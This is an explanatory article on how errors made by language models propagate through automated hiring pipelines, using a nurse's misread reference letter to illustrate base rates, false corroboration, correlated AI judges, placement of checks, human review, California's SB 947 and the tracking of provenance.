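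In general, an error that lowers a score by *d* points changes the decision only for people whose correct score is at least 60 but less than 60 + *d*. Suppose correct scores are spread evenly between 40 and 100. A 30-point error then reverses the decision for half of the people it affects, and a two-point error for one in thirty. If 2% of files contain an error, the chain wrongly rejects 1% of applicants when each error lowers the score by 30 points, but fewer than one in a thousand when each lowers it by two. Real scores tend to bunch together, and small errors cause more rejections when the cut-off is in the middle of the bunch.

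Errors can also raise a score. An invented speciality may put an unsuitable nurse above the cutoff, and that nurse has no reason to complain. An agency that learns about its mistakes only from complaints will hear about even fewer of these errors than mistaken rejections.

### Following 10,000 applicants

The calculation changes again when the chain is used to detect something rare. For the licence field, suppose that 100 of 10,000 applicants have a lapsed licence. The summaries report 90% of the true lapses and wrongly report a lapse for 2% of the other applicants. The extractor then flags 95% of the files where the summary reports a lapse and 0.5% of the files where it reports none. The table shows the average result at each step.

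| | Licence lapsed | Licence current |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 9,900 |
| Summary reports a lapse | 90 | 198 |
| Extractor keeps the report | 85.5 | 188.1 |
| Extractor adds a flag of its own | 0.05 | 48.5 |
| Flagged at the end | 85.6 | 236.6 |

The chain flags about 322 people, and about 237 of them have a current licence. Its *precision*, the share of flagged people whose licence has lapsed, is about 27%. It also misses 14 of the 100 real lapses.

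The chain still gets the licence field right for 97.5% of applicants. Both figures are correct, and they differ because of the *base rate*, the share of people in the group for whom the flagged fact is true. Here the base rate is 1%, so for every person with a real lapse there are 99 others whom the summary could wrongly report as lapsed, and 2% of 9,900 is more than 90% of 100. The same software would have a precision of about 80% at a base rate of 10%, and about 3.5% at a base rate of one in a thousand. A supplier that tested the chain on a sample of half lapsed and half current licences would measure a precision of 97%, which the agency would never see in use.

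Most of the false flags, 188 of 237, begin in the summary. The extractor keeps 95% of invented lapses because it keeps 95% of all reported lapses, and nothing in its input distinguishes an invented one. That 95% is the *survival rate* at this handoff, the share of errors going in that are still there coming out. In general, if a false flag survives a link with probability *s*, and the link adds a false flag to a share *a* of the clean files, then the share of people with a false flag goes from *f* to

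$$s f + a(1-f)$$

For the agency, that is 0.95 × 2% plus 0.5% × 98%, or 2.39%. Another step like the extractor would raise it to 2.76%. That step would also lose some true flags, so precision would fall to 23%. The share of errors that survive varies with the chain. In the experiments in *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026), about 61% of false claims survived to the end of a series of language models with no checks.

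By the same arithmetic, improving the summary would help more than improving the extractor. An error-free extractor would raise precision only from 27% to 31%, while an error-free summary with the same extractor would raise it to 66%. About a third of the flags would still be wrong, because the extractor's half-percent error rate applies to so many people.

The number of wrong rejections is smaller than the number of wrong flags. Suppose a lapsed licence takes 50 points off an applicant's score, so that nobody with the flag can reach 60, and 40% of applicants with current licences would have failed anyway. Of the 237 people with a false flag, about 142 lose a place they should have had. The other 95 would have been rejected anyway, but their records now contain a false reason for it.

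### False corroboration

A careful recruiter who knew that three flags in four were wrong might look for confirmation before rejecting anyone. The value of a second flag depends on where it came from, and the calculation is easiest with odds. Before any flag, the odds that an applicant's licence has lapsed are 1 to 99. Each piece of evidence multiplies them:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{flag}\mid\text{lapsed})}{P(\text{flag}\mid\text{current})}$$

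The chain flags 85.6% of people with a lapsed licence and 2.39% of the rest, so a flag multiplies the odds of a lapse by about 36. This raises the odds from 1 to 99 to 36 to 99, which is the 27% in the table. If another system of the same quality, working from different information, also flags the applicant, the odds multiply by 36 again and the probability of a lapse rises to about 93%.

If the other system copied its flag from the agency, the copy would be there whether or not the licence had lapsed, so it multiplies the odds by 1 and leaves the probability at 27%. Counting copies of one statement as independent confirmations is *false corroboration*. This can easily happen by accident. For example, the agency might send its fields to a hospital, the hospital might load them into its staffing database, and a compliance program might then find that the two databases agree.

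Even occasional copying makes a second flag much weaker evidence. If the second system never copies the agency's answer, a person flagged by both systems has a 93% chance of being flagged correctly. If it copies in one case in ten and otherwise works independently, that chance falls to 72%. If it copies half the time, the chance is 40%.

Language models can make the same mistake. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, gave four models claims about invented people, so the models had little to rely on except the news reports in the prompt. With one report of a false claim, the small model Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the claims as true. With three identical reports from different invented outlets, it accepted 71%. Another small model, phi4, went from 21% to 90%. When the three copies all came from one outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims and phi4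 accepted 62%, so much of the effect came from the number of outlet names.

Two larger models from Google behaved differently. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93% of the false claims after a single report. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% after one report and 76% after three identical copies, a difference that could be chance, but it accepted every claim when the three reports used different words. The result for reworded reports matters more for chains than the result for identical copies, because a language model usually rewords a statement when passing it on. Metales and colleagues also found that a standard program for detecting copied text linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals but none of the articles that a language model had rewritten.

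The researchers then added a note saying that all the reports were reprints of one wire story. With the note, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the claims in identical copies, but it still accepted 36% when the wording differed and the note described the reports as rewrites of one story. The notes barely affected the two small models. All four models are old by late-2026 standards, and the experiment tested news reports rather than personnel files, but it shows that a warning in the prompt is an unreliable defence.

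A blunter instruction, to count each source only once, can also make the estimate worse. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, built an artificial problem with a known right answer, in which two sources give three reports each on a yes-or-no question and each report is right 65% of the time. They told models to use only the earliest report from each source. When the three reports from a source were exact copies, this was the right rule, and it brought Claude Haiku 5.5 closer to the correct probability. When the reports shared a source label but had independent errors, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases and moved further from the correct probability, because they discarded four useful reports out of six. The agency's references from three managers at one hospital are closer to the second case, since they share a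 letterhead but are not copies.

Most real sources fall between exact copies and independent reports. The formula that corrected the sample size for claims from the same summary also works here, and Shao and colleagues cite it for normally distributed errors. It divides the number of sources, *k*, by $1+(k-1)\rho$, where ρ is now the average correlation between the sources' errors. Exact copies have a correlation of 1, so any number of them count as one source.

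*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) uses this formula to calculate how much evidence several language models provide when they agree. Ten judges, built from five small models with two styles of prompt, chose the better of two answers in over a thousand pairs. The average correlation between their errors was 0.21, which made the ten worth about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent, even though the models come from three different companies.

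Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found much the same with nine somewhat older models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people on each item. Their nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When the models were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items.

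These tests concern judgments about text, so their exact figures won't carry over to licence records, but they do make it unwise for the agency to treat a second language model's reading of the same file as an independent flag. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the broader point that programs sharing a model family, a document collection or an earlier tool give less independent information than their number suggests. Very different models may give more independent readings. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, the strongest models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with the small models' errors. But if a faint scan makes the expiry date unreadable, every model that reads the scan has the same problem, and the agency would learn more from the nursing regulator's register.

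### Matching records to people

Before a program can count flags, it has to determine which records belong to the same person. Comparing every pair of records takes a lot of computation, so software often skips some comparisons. If records A and B belong to one person, and so do B and C, the program infers that A and C do too without comparing them. Language models now make some of the comparisons, answering yes or no to whether two records belong to the same person.

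A wrong answer then spreads to pairs the model was never asked about. If a model correctly matches A with B but wrongly says that B and C differ, the software infers that A and C differ as well. Two pairs are now wrong, and no logical check will find the error because the results are consistent with each other. Gui and Shen (2026) show in *How Much Does One Wrong Answer Cost?* that splitting one person's records into groups of *a* and *b* makes *a* × *b* pairs wrong. If eight records split into one and seven, seven pairs are wrong, and if they split into four and four, sixteen are.

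The order in which the software asks whether two records match affects how many errors result. Gui and Shen simulated 100 records that all belonged together and made 10% of the answers wrong at random. Asking about every pair, with no shortcut, would leave 10% of pairs wrong. The software wrongly separated 17.4% of pairs when it began by comparing one record with all the others, and 45.8% when it asked in random order. A random order builds long strings of matches, and a break in the middle cuts off many records at once.

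They also tested a real model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on a collection of research paper citations. It got 6.6% of the answers wrong. Each wrong answer led to an average of 1.23 wrong pairs when one record came first and 2.31 in random order. Asking about the most similar records first gave the lowest average, 0.85, because the model made few mistakes on near-identical citations. When the researchers scattered the same number of errors at random, the average for that order rose to 3.48. The model is very small, and citations are easier to tell apart than people who share a name, so only the pattern is likely to carry over.

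A wrong split and a wrong merge harm a person in different ways. A split might leave ten years of Duarte's experience under a former surname, making her look like a newcomer. A merge with another M. Duarte would attach all of that woman's flags to her. In Gui and Shen's mathematics, a single wrong merge damages only the two people involved, however large the database is. For those two, it also undermines any check for corroboration, because several sound, independent records can then show the same lapse when it belongs to someone else.

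### Employers that share a vendor

A rejected applicant can usually apply elsewhere, which gives them another chance if employers make their mistakes independently. The agency's chain gives a false licence flag to 2.39% of people whose licence is current. If four agencies each ran a chain of this quality independently, about one in three million nurses with a current licence would get a false flag from all four. If all four agencies bought the same profile from one vendor, about one in 42 would.

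No study has measured this for AI-written summaries, but there is good evidence about shared hiring software. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company that has job applicants play online games measuring traits such as planning and attitude to risk. The records cover about 3.4 million people, 4.2 million applications and 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. A model for each position turned the game results into a score between 0 and 1. The researchers counted a score below 0.5 as a rejection, since employers with thousands of applicants were unlikely to consider those with lower scores.

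About 42% of applications fell below the line. If the decisions were independent and every position had that rejection rate, about 3% of people who applied four times would be rejected every time. The actual figure was 10%. Among people who applied to exactly ten positions it was 4%, also well above chance, but that is only about 20 of 522 people. The researchers found no such excess in an earlier study that had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the team's summary for a general audience, takes this as a sign that concentration among vendors matters. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two datasets differ in other ways, including the jobs and countries covered.

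The team also reran the vendor's software to see what would have happened if people had applied more widely. Each of the 939 sampled applicants would have passed at least 52 of 495 models. Within the limited range of jobs people realistically apply to, however, an applicant needed about 25 applications to bring the risk of failing all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

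The study did not measure how good the applicants were, so some of those who failed everywhere may have been a poor fit for the jobs they chose. Its scores also came from games, not generated statements. But it shows that employers who buy from one vendor make linked decisions, and a false statement in a shared profile would reach those employers in the same way.

Buying from different vendors may help less than it seems to. Kim and colleagues had 20 language models rate real CVs against job descriptions, then simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When 20 firms used varied models, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had chosen independently, the figure would have been about 0.3%.

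This may matter less than it appears. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that firms with the same ranking still can't all hire the same people. Once a firm has taken its favourite, the next firm chooses from those who remain, so rejection by one firm need not mean rejection by all. The same number of people may go without jobs whether or not firms share an algorithm, though they will be different people. In a simulated market where each firm hired one person, Kim and colleagues found that the applicants who got jobs ended up with employers they liked better when all the firms used the same model.

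The argument works best when employers go down a list until they have filled their places. It is weaker for a fixed cut-off such as the agency's 60, because a score of 48 stays below it however many better-placed applicants take other jobs. The argument also concerns only totals, and an unchanged total does not make up for the harm to people who are left out because of someone else's false statements about them.

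### When a decision becomes the next system's data

In a chain, information runs one way, from the source record to the decision. Feedback occurs when the decision becomes an input to a later decision. The agency might store each rejection and include it in the scoring program's input when the same person applies again. A false flag would then count against Duarte a second time, through the stored rejection, even if the new summary were accurate.

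Suppose instead that the agency stores a probability and updates it with each application. After one false licence flag, the stored probability is 27%, which is a fair reading of the evidence. A year later she applies again with the same badly scanned licence, the summary repeats the mistake, and the program treats the new flag as fresh evidence. The probability rises to 93%, and a third application raises it to 99.8%. The evidence has not changed since the first year, so the probability should still be 27%. This is false corroboration again, with copies of the same error dated a year apart.

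The vendor in the study by Bommasani and colleagues reused data more simply. It kept each applicant's game results for 330 days and applied them to any new application in that time, so one poor result could affect several applications. It also trained each model to recognise people who resembled a group of at least 50 current employees in the role. Applicants the employer had rejected could not be in that group, so a wrong rejection could affect later models by keeping a person out of the training examples, although the researchers did not measure whether it did.

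Training on past decisions is riskier still when nobody checks them. The agency never opens the files of people it rejects, so it cannot learn that 237 of its 322 licence flags were false. If it used those records to train a new program to spot lapsed licences, nearly three-quarters of the examples labelled "lapsed" would be wrong. The new program might still score very well when tested against the agency's own records, because they contain the same mistakes. Li and colleagues warn of a similar loop in medicine, where one language model's grades are used to train another model. If both models have the same gaps in their knowledge, the grading model gives high marks to errors it fails to recognise. Three of the 49 studies they reviewed used grades in this way, and the loop remains a theoretical concern.

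Errors can also persist in systems that keep a memory between sessions. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) reports experiments on two small language models that stored notes from earlier turns of a conversation. An error strongly affected the models' ordinary answers at first, but this effect faded. The error lasted longer in the stored notes, and targeted questions could still bring it out after the ordinary answers looked normal. A checker at the agency who read only this year's summary of Duarte's file could find it correct even though last year's disciplinary entry was still in the memory used to write next year's summary.

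## Placing checks along the chain

A check can find an error only by comparing it with something that contradicts it, so a check on the summary can miss errors even though most of the agency's false licence flags begin there. In Ms Duarte's case, many comparisons find nothing wrong. Recalculating her score from the fields gives 48, the score on record. A program that compares the fields with the summary finds "yes" in the disciplinary field and a sentence about disciplinary proceedings in the summary, and will probably accept the match. A claim-by-claim comparison of the summary with the reference letter finds nothing false either. The error shows only when someone compares the disciplinary field with the letter.

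The agency's options differ in cost and in how it would notice that a check had failed.

| Check | Cost | How a missed error shows |
|---|---|---|
| Summary against the applicant's file | A second reading of every file | Only if someone later samples summaries and compares them with the files |
| Output at every handoff | Little computing, but staff must write rules for each handoff | Errors that no rule covers pass silently |
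| Final decision only | One comparison per applicant | The score agrees with the fields, so nothing looks wrong until an applicant complains |
| Human reviewer | Minutes of staff time per file | Reviewers approve almost everything |

A check that follows fixed rules, such as "the licence number in the fields must also appear in the licence record", can take very little computing. The rule-based checks in *Signed but Not Safe* (2026), a study of handoffs between language models, took microseconds. The study also tested a language model as the checker and counted unreadable verdicts as no flag, because a real monitor that produced no verdict would let the work through. Engineers call this failing open. If the agency's checker failed open, a week in which it crashed would look the same as a week without errors, so files without a verdict should go to a person.

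*Maat* (2026) describes a rule-based checker for teams of language models and gives the example of a program that confuses two patients. Later programs accept the wrong identity and build a coherent record around it, so the best place to stop the error is the handoff where it first appears. The checker can stop it there because a patient identifier either matches or doesn't. But it can reject only the defects that its rules describe, and few people would think to write a rule that separates witnesses from the accused.

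### An experiment with 346 false figures

*The Hallucination Snowball* provides the most detailed evidence on where to place checks. It tested a chain of four language models that write reports on companies. The model in the Researcher role was the only one given the official filings, and it extracted figures from them. The Analyst calculated changes and ratios from those figures, the Writer turned the analysis into 300 to 500 words of prose, and the Reviewer checked the prose for internal consistency.

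The experiment used 140 questions from FinanceBench, a public set of questions with known answers about company filings. After the Researcher finished, a program changed two or three figures per question, 346 in all. It changed dollar amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. The other models then worked from the altered text.

The researchers ran this chain without checks, with a check on the finished report, and with the same check at all three handoffs. The check was an ordinary program, with no language model, that compared figures with the correct ones and allowed a 2% difference for rounding. At the handoffs, it marked the wrong figures and instructed the next model to use corrected ones.

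| | No checks | Check at the end | Check at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| False figures that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports with no surviving false figure | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality of the report, out of 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Nearly 40% of the false figures disappeared even without checks, probably because the later models left some figures out.

The handoff checks added about 0.9 seconds per report, while each model took three to five seconds. They raised one false alarm in 266 interventions. Quality scores were lower with these checks, which the researchers attribute mainly to 87 interventions in which the next model dropped the false figure without adding the correct one. The size of the loss is uncertain. The end check could not alter a report, so the scores of 4.16 and 4.44 come from effectively the same chain, and their 0.28 gap suggests a lot of noise.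 The score also measured only consistency, so a fluent report built on a false figure could get full marks.

### Why a raw fact is easier to check

The paper illustrates the process with Boeing's cost of sales. Suppose the Researcher reports $71.2 billion when the figure in the filing is $63.1 billion. Anyone with the filing can find this error by looking up one number. The Analyst then writes that costs rose by 8.3%. To check that, a reader also needs the previous year's figure and has to redo the division. The Writer turns the rise into "significant cost headwinds", a phrase that matches no line of the filing, and the Reviewer approves the report because it is internally consistent.

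The study measured this decline by running two detectors on the output of each model in the chain. One was a matching program that had the correct figures, and the other was a language model, GPT-4o, that had to judge by plausibility alone.

| Output of | Matching program | GPT-4o without the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 91.9% | 72.0% |
| Analyst | 73.1% | 60.4% |
| Writer | 65.0% | 53.2% |
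| Reviewer | 67.1% | 50.9% |

By the end of the chain, neither detector could find 23.7% of the false figures. Most of the loss in detection came when the Analyst turned figures into calculations and the Writer turned calculations into prose. The Reviewer made few changes, and detection rates stayed about the same at that step.

A score is even harder to trace back than a paragraph. Many combinations of fields add up to 48, so nobody can tell from the number whether any field was wrong, or which one. Before the scoring step, the agency has a definite claim (disciplinary finding: yes) and a letter that contradicts it.

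Better models still miss errors if they can't see the source. Four other models looked for suspicious figures in the Researcher's output, where detection is easiest. The weakest, Llama 3 70B, caught 51.4% and the strongest, Qwen3.5, caught 87.0%. Qwen3.5 found 98% of the false percentages but only 86% of the false dollar amounts, since a cost that is wrong by a fifth can still be believable for a large company. Likewise, if the summary gives Duarte eight years of surgical experience instead of eleven, no checker can notice without opening the file.

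### How far the result can be trusted

The gap between 58.4% and 16.2% does not prove that late checks are useless, because the two versions differed in more than timing. The check at the end could only detect errors. No model came after it to correct them, so the false figures stayed in the report whether or not the program spotted them. The 2.3-point improvement over no checks therefore reflects variation between two runs of the same chain. In the detection test, the matching program still recognised about two-thirds of the false figures at the last stage. An end check that could send the report back for correction might have removed many of them, but the study did not test one.

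They recommend prioritizing checks at the handoff from Researcher to Analyst, because the check there caught 75.4% of the false figures, against 51.7% at the next handoff and 10.7% at the last. These percentages are shares of all 346 false figures, but fewer remained in the text by the later handoffs. Of the false figures still present at each handoff, the checks caught roughly 78%, 74% and 43%, so the last check seems weaker than the earlier ones but much more effective than 10.7% suggests.

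Catching a false figure also did not always remove it. After the first check, 70.2% of the false figures still appeared in the Analyst's output, compared with 92.2% in the chain without checks. The share fell to 24.6% only after the second check, compared with 65.9% without checks. Repeated warnings seem to account for much of the reduction, and no version of the chain had only the early check, so these results don't show that a single check on the summary would give the agency most of the benefit.

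The paper also predicts survival by multiplying the shares of errors that escape each check. This gives 10.6%, but the measured rate was 16.2%. The paper attributes the gap to reformatted numbers, such as "$71.2 billion" rewritten as "71.2B". Another likely reason is that the checks tended to miss the same errors. Together, the two later checks caught only 1.5% of the 346 figures that the early one had missed, so, as with the overlapping judges, the three checks were far less effective than three independent ones would have been.

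Checking was unusually easy in this experiment because every false statement was a number, the checking program knew the right answer, and none of the errors were subtle. The researchers didn't test changes of less than 5%, which a 2% tolerance would often let through. The chain was a straight line of models passing prose to one another, and the researchers note that passing structured fields or citations to the source might prevent some of the damage without any checks. The models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones would probably follow the instructions to correct a figure more reliably.

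### Applying it to statements about people

Some statements about people, such as a licence number, an expiry date or a date of birth, are much like the figures in the experiment because each has one right value. A program can compare that value with the nursing regulator's register in a fraction of a second. The low false-alarm rate may well carry over to these fields, provided the checker has matched the right person. The 16.2% can't, because it depends on how well the later models followed instructions.

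The statement "was involved in disciplinary proceedings" has no register entry to check it against, so a language model or a person has to read the letter and decide whether it supports the statement. Either will sometimes get it wrong. No experiment has yet placed checks along a chain that handles such statements about people.

Gaps like those in the corrected financial reports would be a more serious problem at the agency. A reader may notice that a figure is missing from a report, but a scoring program may treat an empty field as zero. If a check deletes a doubtful "eleven years' experience" and leaves the field empty, Duarte could lose more points than she would have from the original error. The check should restore the value from the file or hold the application until a person does.

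The mechanism should carry over, because it depends only on later steps discarding information. In Duarte's case, though, the earliest check would miss the error, because the vague summary would pass. The agency's most useful check is therefore at the handoff before scoring. It should compare each field with the applicant's file, so the checker needs continued access to that file. Comparing a field with the summary tests only whether the extractor copied the summary faithfully.

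An agency that can't check everything could check applicants who fall just short of the cut-off. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Kurni, 2026) compares a similar rule, checking close votes among language models, with checking the same number of votes at random. Models can share one wrong source, so a lopsided vote can still be wrong.

Scores have the same weakness. Suppose again that correct scores are spread evenly between 40 and 100, and that the agency reviews every score from 55 up to the cut-off of 60, about a quarter of all rejections. People wrongly rejected because of a 30-point error score anywhere between 30 and 60, so the review reaches one in six of them and misses Duarte, who scored 48. Reviewing a random quarter of rejections would reach one in four. The rule works far better for a two-point error, because everyone wrongly rejected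 scores between 58 and 60. Checking near the cut-off therefore finds small errors but misses most large ones, so the agency needs some random checks as well.

### Human reviewers

Many organisations rely on a human reviewer as their main safeguard. In one survey, 80% of organisations using AI in hiring said they did not reject applicants without human review, according to Kyra Wilson, who led a University of Washington experiment on how such reviewers behave.

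The case for human review is strong in principle because people can do things that no matching program can. They can notice an error that nobody anticipated, as the police in Heber City did with the frog. A recruiter who reads Duarte's reference can see that she was a witness and, if the letter is unclear, can phone the ward manager. A person can also ask Duarte for her side and take responsibility for the answer.

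In the Washington experiment, presented in October 2025, 528 Americans recruited online chose people to interview for 16 jobs, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. For each job they read a description and five CVs and chose three candidates. Two candidates were white men, two were equally qualified Asian, Black or Hispanic men, and the fifth was an unqualified candidate included to help hide the purpose of the test. Participants chose once without AI, then with AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased towards one race, or severely biased.

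Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, participants picked white and non-white candidates at equal rates. With biased recommendations, they tended to favour whichever group the AI favoured. When the bias was severe, their choices matched the AI's about 90% of the time. Bias fell by 13% when participants began with an implicit association test, which tries to measure unconscious preferences.

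These participants had the CVs in front of them, so access to the source was not enough to make their judgments independent of the AI. But the four main candidates were equally qualified, and nothing in any CV contradicted the recommendation. Following it was not an identifiable mistake on any one job, and the bias appears only across many choices. The experiment therefore shows how far people defer to a recommendation when the file gives them no reason to disagree. People may do better when the file plainly contradicts the AI, as Duarte's letter does. The participants were also not recruiters, and the AI was simulated.

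Recruiters do not seem to check AI output against its source very often. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 American recruiting professionals between September and December 2025. Most felt that they made the decisions, and one asked, "I'm the deciding factor, right?" Yet many passed on AI interview summaries with little or no checking. One recruiter pasted them into candidates' files for the hiring manager. The full transcripts were available, but "it's very uncommon that someone will actually go and review them". Another recruiter could "almost blindly" move forward the 15% of applicants that an AI agent had approved, and still felt in control because she had instructed it.

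A third recruiter used an AI filter for the initial screening and saw no need to check the candidates it rejected. This is the riskiest habit for someone like Duarte, because nobody interviews the people the filter rejects.

The interviews also suggest why recruiters check so little. Some of their employers had made using AI a company goal, and AI-written applications had given recruiters more to read. Surati and colleagues also found signs that recruiters, especially junior ones, were losing practice at evaluating candidates themselves. Several distrusted polished applications and relied on instinct and "vibe checks", which bring back the biases that many hoped AI would remove. The sample is small, and the team had to contact 560 people on LinkedIn to find most of the participants. All the participants used generative AI and described their habits from memory, so the study shows how review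 fails in practice but doesn't measure how often.

A reviewer who sees only the summary can judge only whether it sounds right, like the models that searched for suspicious figures without the filings. So the reviewer needs the file and time to read it. At 15 minutes a file, reading all 10,000 applications would take the agency 2,500 hours. Reading only the 322 with a licence flag would take about 80 hours, or roughly two weeks' work for one person.

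The benefit of those 80 hours depends on how the reviewer uses them. Of the 322 flags, about 237 are false. If the reviewer upholds nine flags in ten without regard to the evidence, true and false flags fall in equal proportion, and precision stays at 27%. If the reviewer instead looks up each licence in the regulator's register, removes 90% of the false flags and keeps 95% of the true ones, precision rises to about 77%. The 14 real lapses that the chain missed would still get through, because nobody reviews files without a flag.

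This also gives the agency a simple way to detect rubber-stamping. Since roughly three flags in four are false, a careful reviewer should overturn most of them, and one who overturns only a tenth probably isn't opening the files. The Washington results also suggest having reviewers read the file and write down their own view before they see the score, though the researchers did not test this.

Reviewers also need the authority to stop the process. An analysis by California's Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement (2026) recounts the case of a Mr Diallo, which the BBC reported in 2018 and in which no AI wrote anything false. Diallo's entry pass stopped working, the company's systems locked him out one after another, and staff escorted him from the building. His manager knew something was wrong but could not act on it. The company took three weeks to work out that a previous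 manager, who had been laid off, had not renewed Diallo's contract in a new computer system, and that the system had treated this as a dismissal. Diallo lost three weeks' pay.

### California's SB 947

The committee was considering a bill that made human review a legal duty. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill, SB 947, nicknamed the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. He had vetoed an earlier version, SB 7, in October 2025. According to HR Dive, he objected that it imposed notice requirements on firms using "even the most innocuous tools". The Senate passed the new bill by 28 votes to 10 and the Assembly by 53 to 14. According to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), a union federation sponsored it and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it over compliance costs and penalties.

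The enacted text of SB 947, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies primarily on one must direct a human to corroborate the decision. If the human can't do so, or concludes that the system's output is "inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading", the employer may not use that output for the decision. The employer must tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on such a system and that a human reviewed the decision, and the employee can ask for a description of the personal data the system used. In court, the employer must show that it complied or that it did not rely primarily on the system. The civil penalty is $500 per violation.

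The enacted text does not require independent verification, although descriptions of the law often mention it. The version the Senate committee analysed in April required employers to have a human reviewer carry out an "independent investigation". *CA Senate Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026), a press release from the office of the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, still referred to "independent verification" in May. By the final vote in August, the office's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026) mentioned only "verification". An overview by the law firm Epstein Becker Green (2026) kept the old wording after the bill had passed. Lawmakers also dropped a clause that would have let workers sue under the act, as successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show, and left enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors.

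The missing word matters a great deal for false statements. Under the final text, the human may corroborate the decision with "data that was collected or used to produce" the system's output. Suppose an AI-written incident summary wrongly blames a nurse for a drug error, and a scoring program recommends dismissal based on that summary. A manager who then finds the drug error in the summary has corroborated the recommendation with the same false statement that produced it. Personnel files, which the law lists as another acceptable source, may contain a copy of the same summary.

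A careful employer could do much better within the same rules, since the list also includes witness interviews and the employee's own work. The law firm CDF Labor Law (2026) reads the list as material that a manager will need to review, but under the law's text, supporting information only "may include" these items, so one could be enough. The law also doesn't set a minimum review time or require the reviewer to go back to the source record. Its clearest contribution is the reviewer's authority, since the employer can't legally use an output that the reviewer finds to be wrong.

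The act covers discipline and dismissal but not hiring. It would protect a nurse whom the agency already employed in California, but not an applicant such as Duarte.

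## Keeping the source attached to each statement

The agency's most useful check compares each field with the applicant's file, so the checker has to know which document and sentence the field came from. A statement's *provenance* is the record of where it came from, what made it and how anyone has changed it since. A reference letter contains most of its own provenance: a signature, a date and the writer's own words. Ms Duarte's letter loses all of this before her result reaches a hospital.

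### How the source disappears

Suppose the ward manager added a small doubt to the account of the hearing, and the agency shares its screening results with a hospital group, which enters them in its staffing database.

| Stage | What the record contains | What has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Reference letter | "As far as I recall, she reported a colleague's drug error and gave evidence at the hearing" | Nothing |
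| Summary | "Duarte was involved in disciplinary proceedings over a drug error" | The speaker, the doubt, and Duarte's role as a witness |
| Field | Disciplinary finding: yes | The subject of the hearing, and any sign that the answer came from a vague sentence |
| Score | 48 | Which field cost her the points |
| Hospital database | "Failed agency screening" | The score, the cut-off, and the fact that nobody at the agency read the file |

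Each step works as its designers intended. A summary has to be short, a yes-or-no field makes thousands of applicants searchable, and a score ranks them. But someone reading the letter could ask whether the ward manager had attended the hearing, while the summary doesn't say who made the claim, so its reader doesn't know whom to ask. The yes-or-no field also can't record doubt, so even a careful summary, such as "reportedly gave evidence as a witness", would lose its "reportedly" there.

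Nobody can trace the hospital's entry or the score to its cause. If a hospital manager phones the agency to ask about Duarte, the agency will probably say that the disciplinary field is "yes" and the score is 48, which sounds like confirmation.

In *The Invisible Ripple Effect* (2026), Eldar Haber, a law professor at the University of Haifa, argues that AI-generated errors can spread through professional networks until nobody can tell them from legitimate knowledge. In his theory, the first reader accepts the error because the text is polished and confident, then puts it in a brief, a report or a database, which gives the next reader a better reason to trust it. The error gains authority and becomes harder to question with each reuse, although nobody has added any evidence.

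Haber distinguishes this from an information cascade, in which people set aside their own judgment because they see what others chose. Here even the first reader defers to the text, before anyone else has endorsed it. It also differs from the sudden accidents that the sociologist Charles Perrow described in tightly connected systems such as power plants, because the damage builds up slowly through unnoticed reuse.

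Most of Haber's opening examples show errors entering the record, and fewer show them spreading. They include a White House health report of May 2025 with fabricated sources, and a database that listed 979 court cases involving AI hallucinations by March 2026. The clearest case of reuse is a set of AI-written finance articles with arithmetic mistakes, which the news site CNET published and its sister site Bankrate also carried. People caught all of these errors. An error that had fully blended in would not appear in any list, so the theory is plausible but hard to test. It may fit personal records better than citations, because anyone can look up a court case, as Neill-Fraser's lawyers eventually did in Tasmania, but a hospital can't look up Duarte's reference letter.

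Haber wants rules that target the spread of errors as well as their production, in five stages: prevention, containment, control, mitigation and resilience. People need a way to trace a flawed statement to its source, both to contain it before someone adopts it and to correct the decisions it has already shaped.

### A record for each statement

The agency could attach a short record to every field. For Duarte's disciplinary field, it might look like this:

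| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Statement | Disciplinary finding: yes |
| Source record | Reference letter from her former ward manager, received 4 May 2026 |
| Passage relied on | "As far as I recall, she reported a colleague's drug error and gave evidence at the hearing" |
| Software | Summary: language model, version 3.1. Field: extractor, version 2.4 |
| Time | 6 May 2026, 02:14 |
| Reviewer | None |
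| Confidence | 0.97 that the summary reports disciplinary proceedings |
| Later edits | None |
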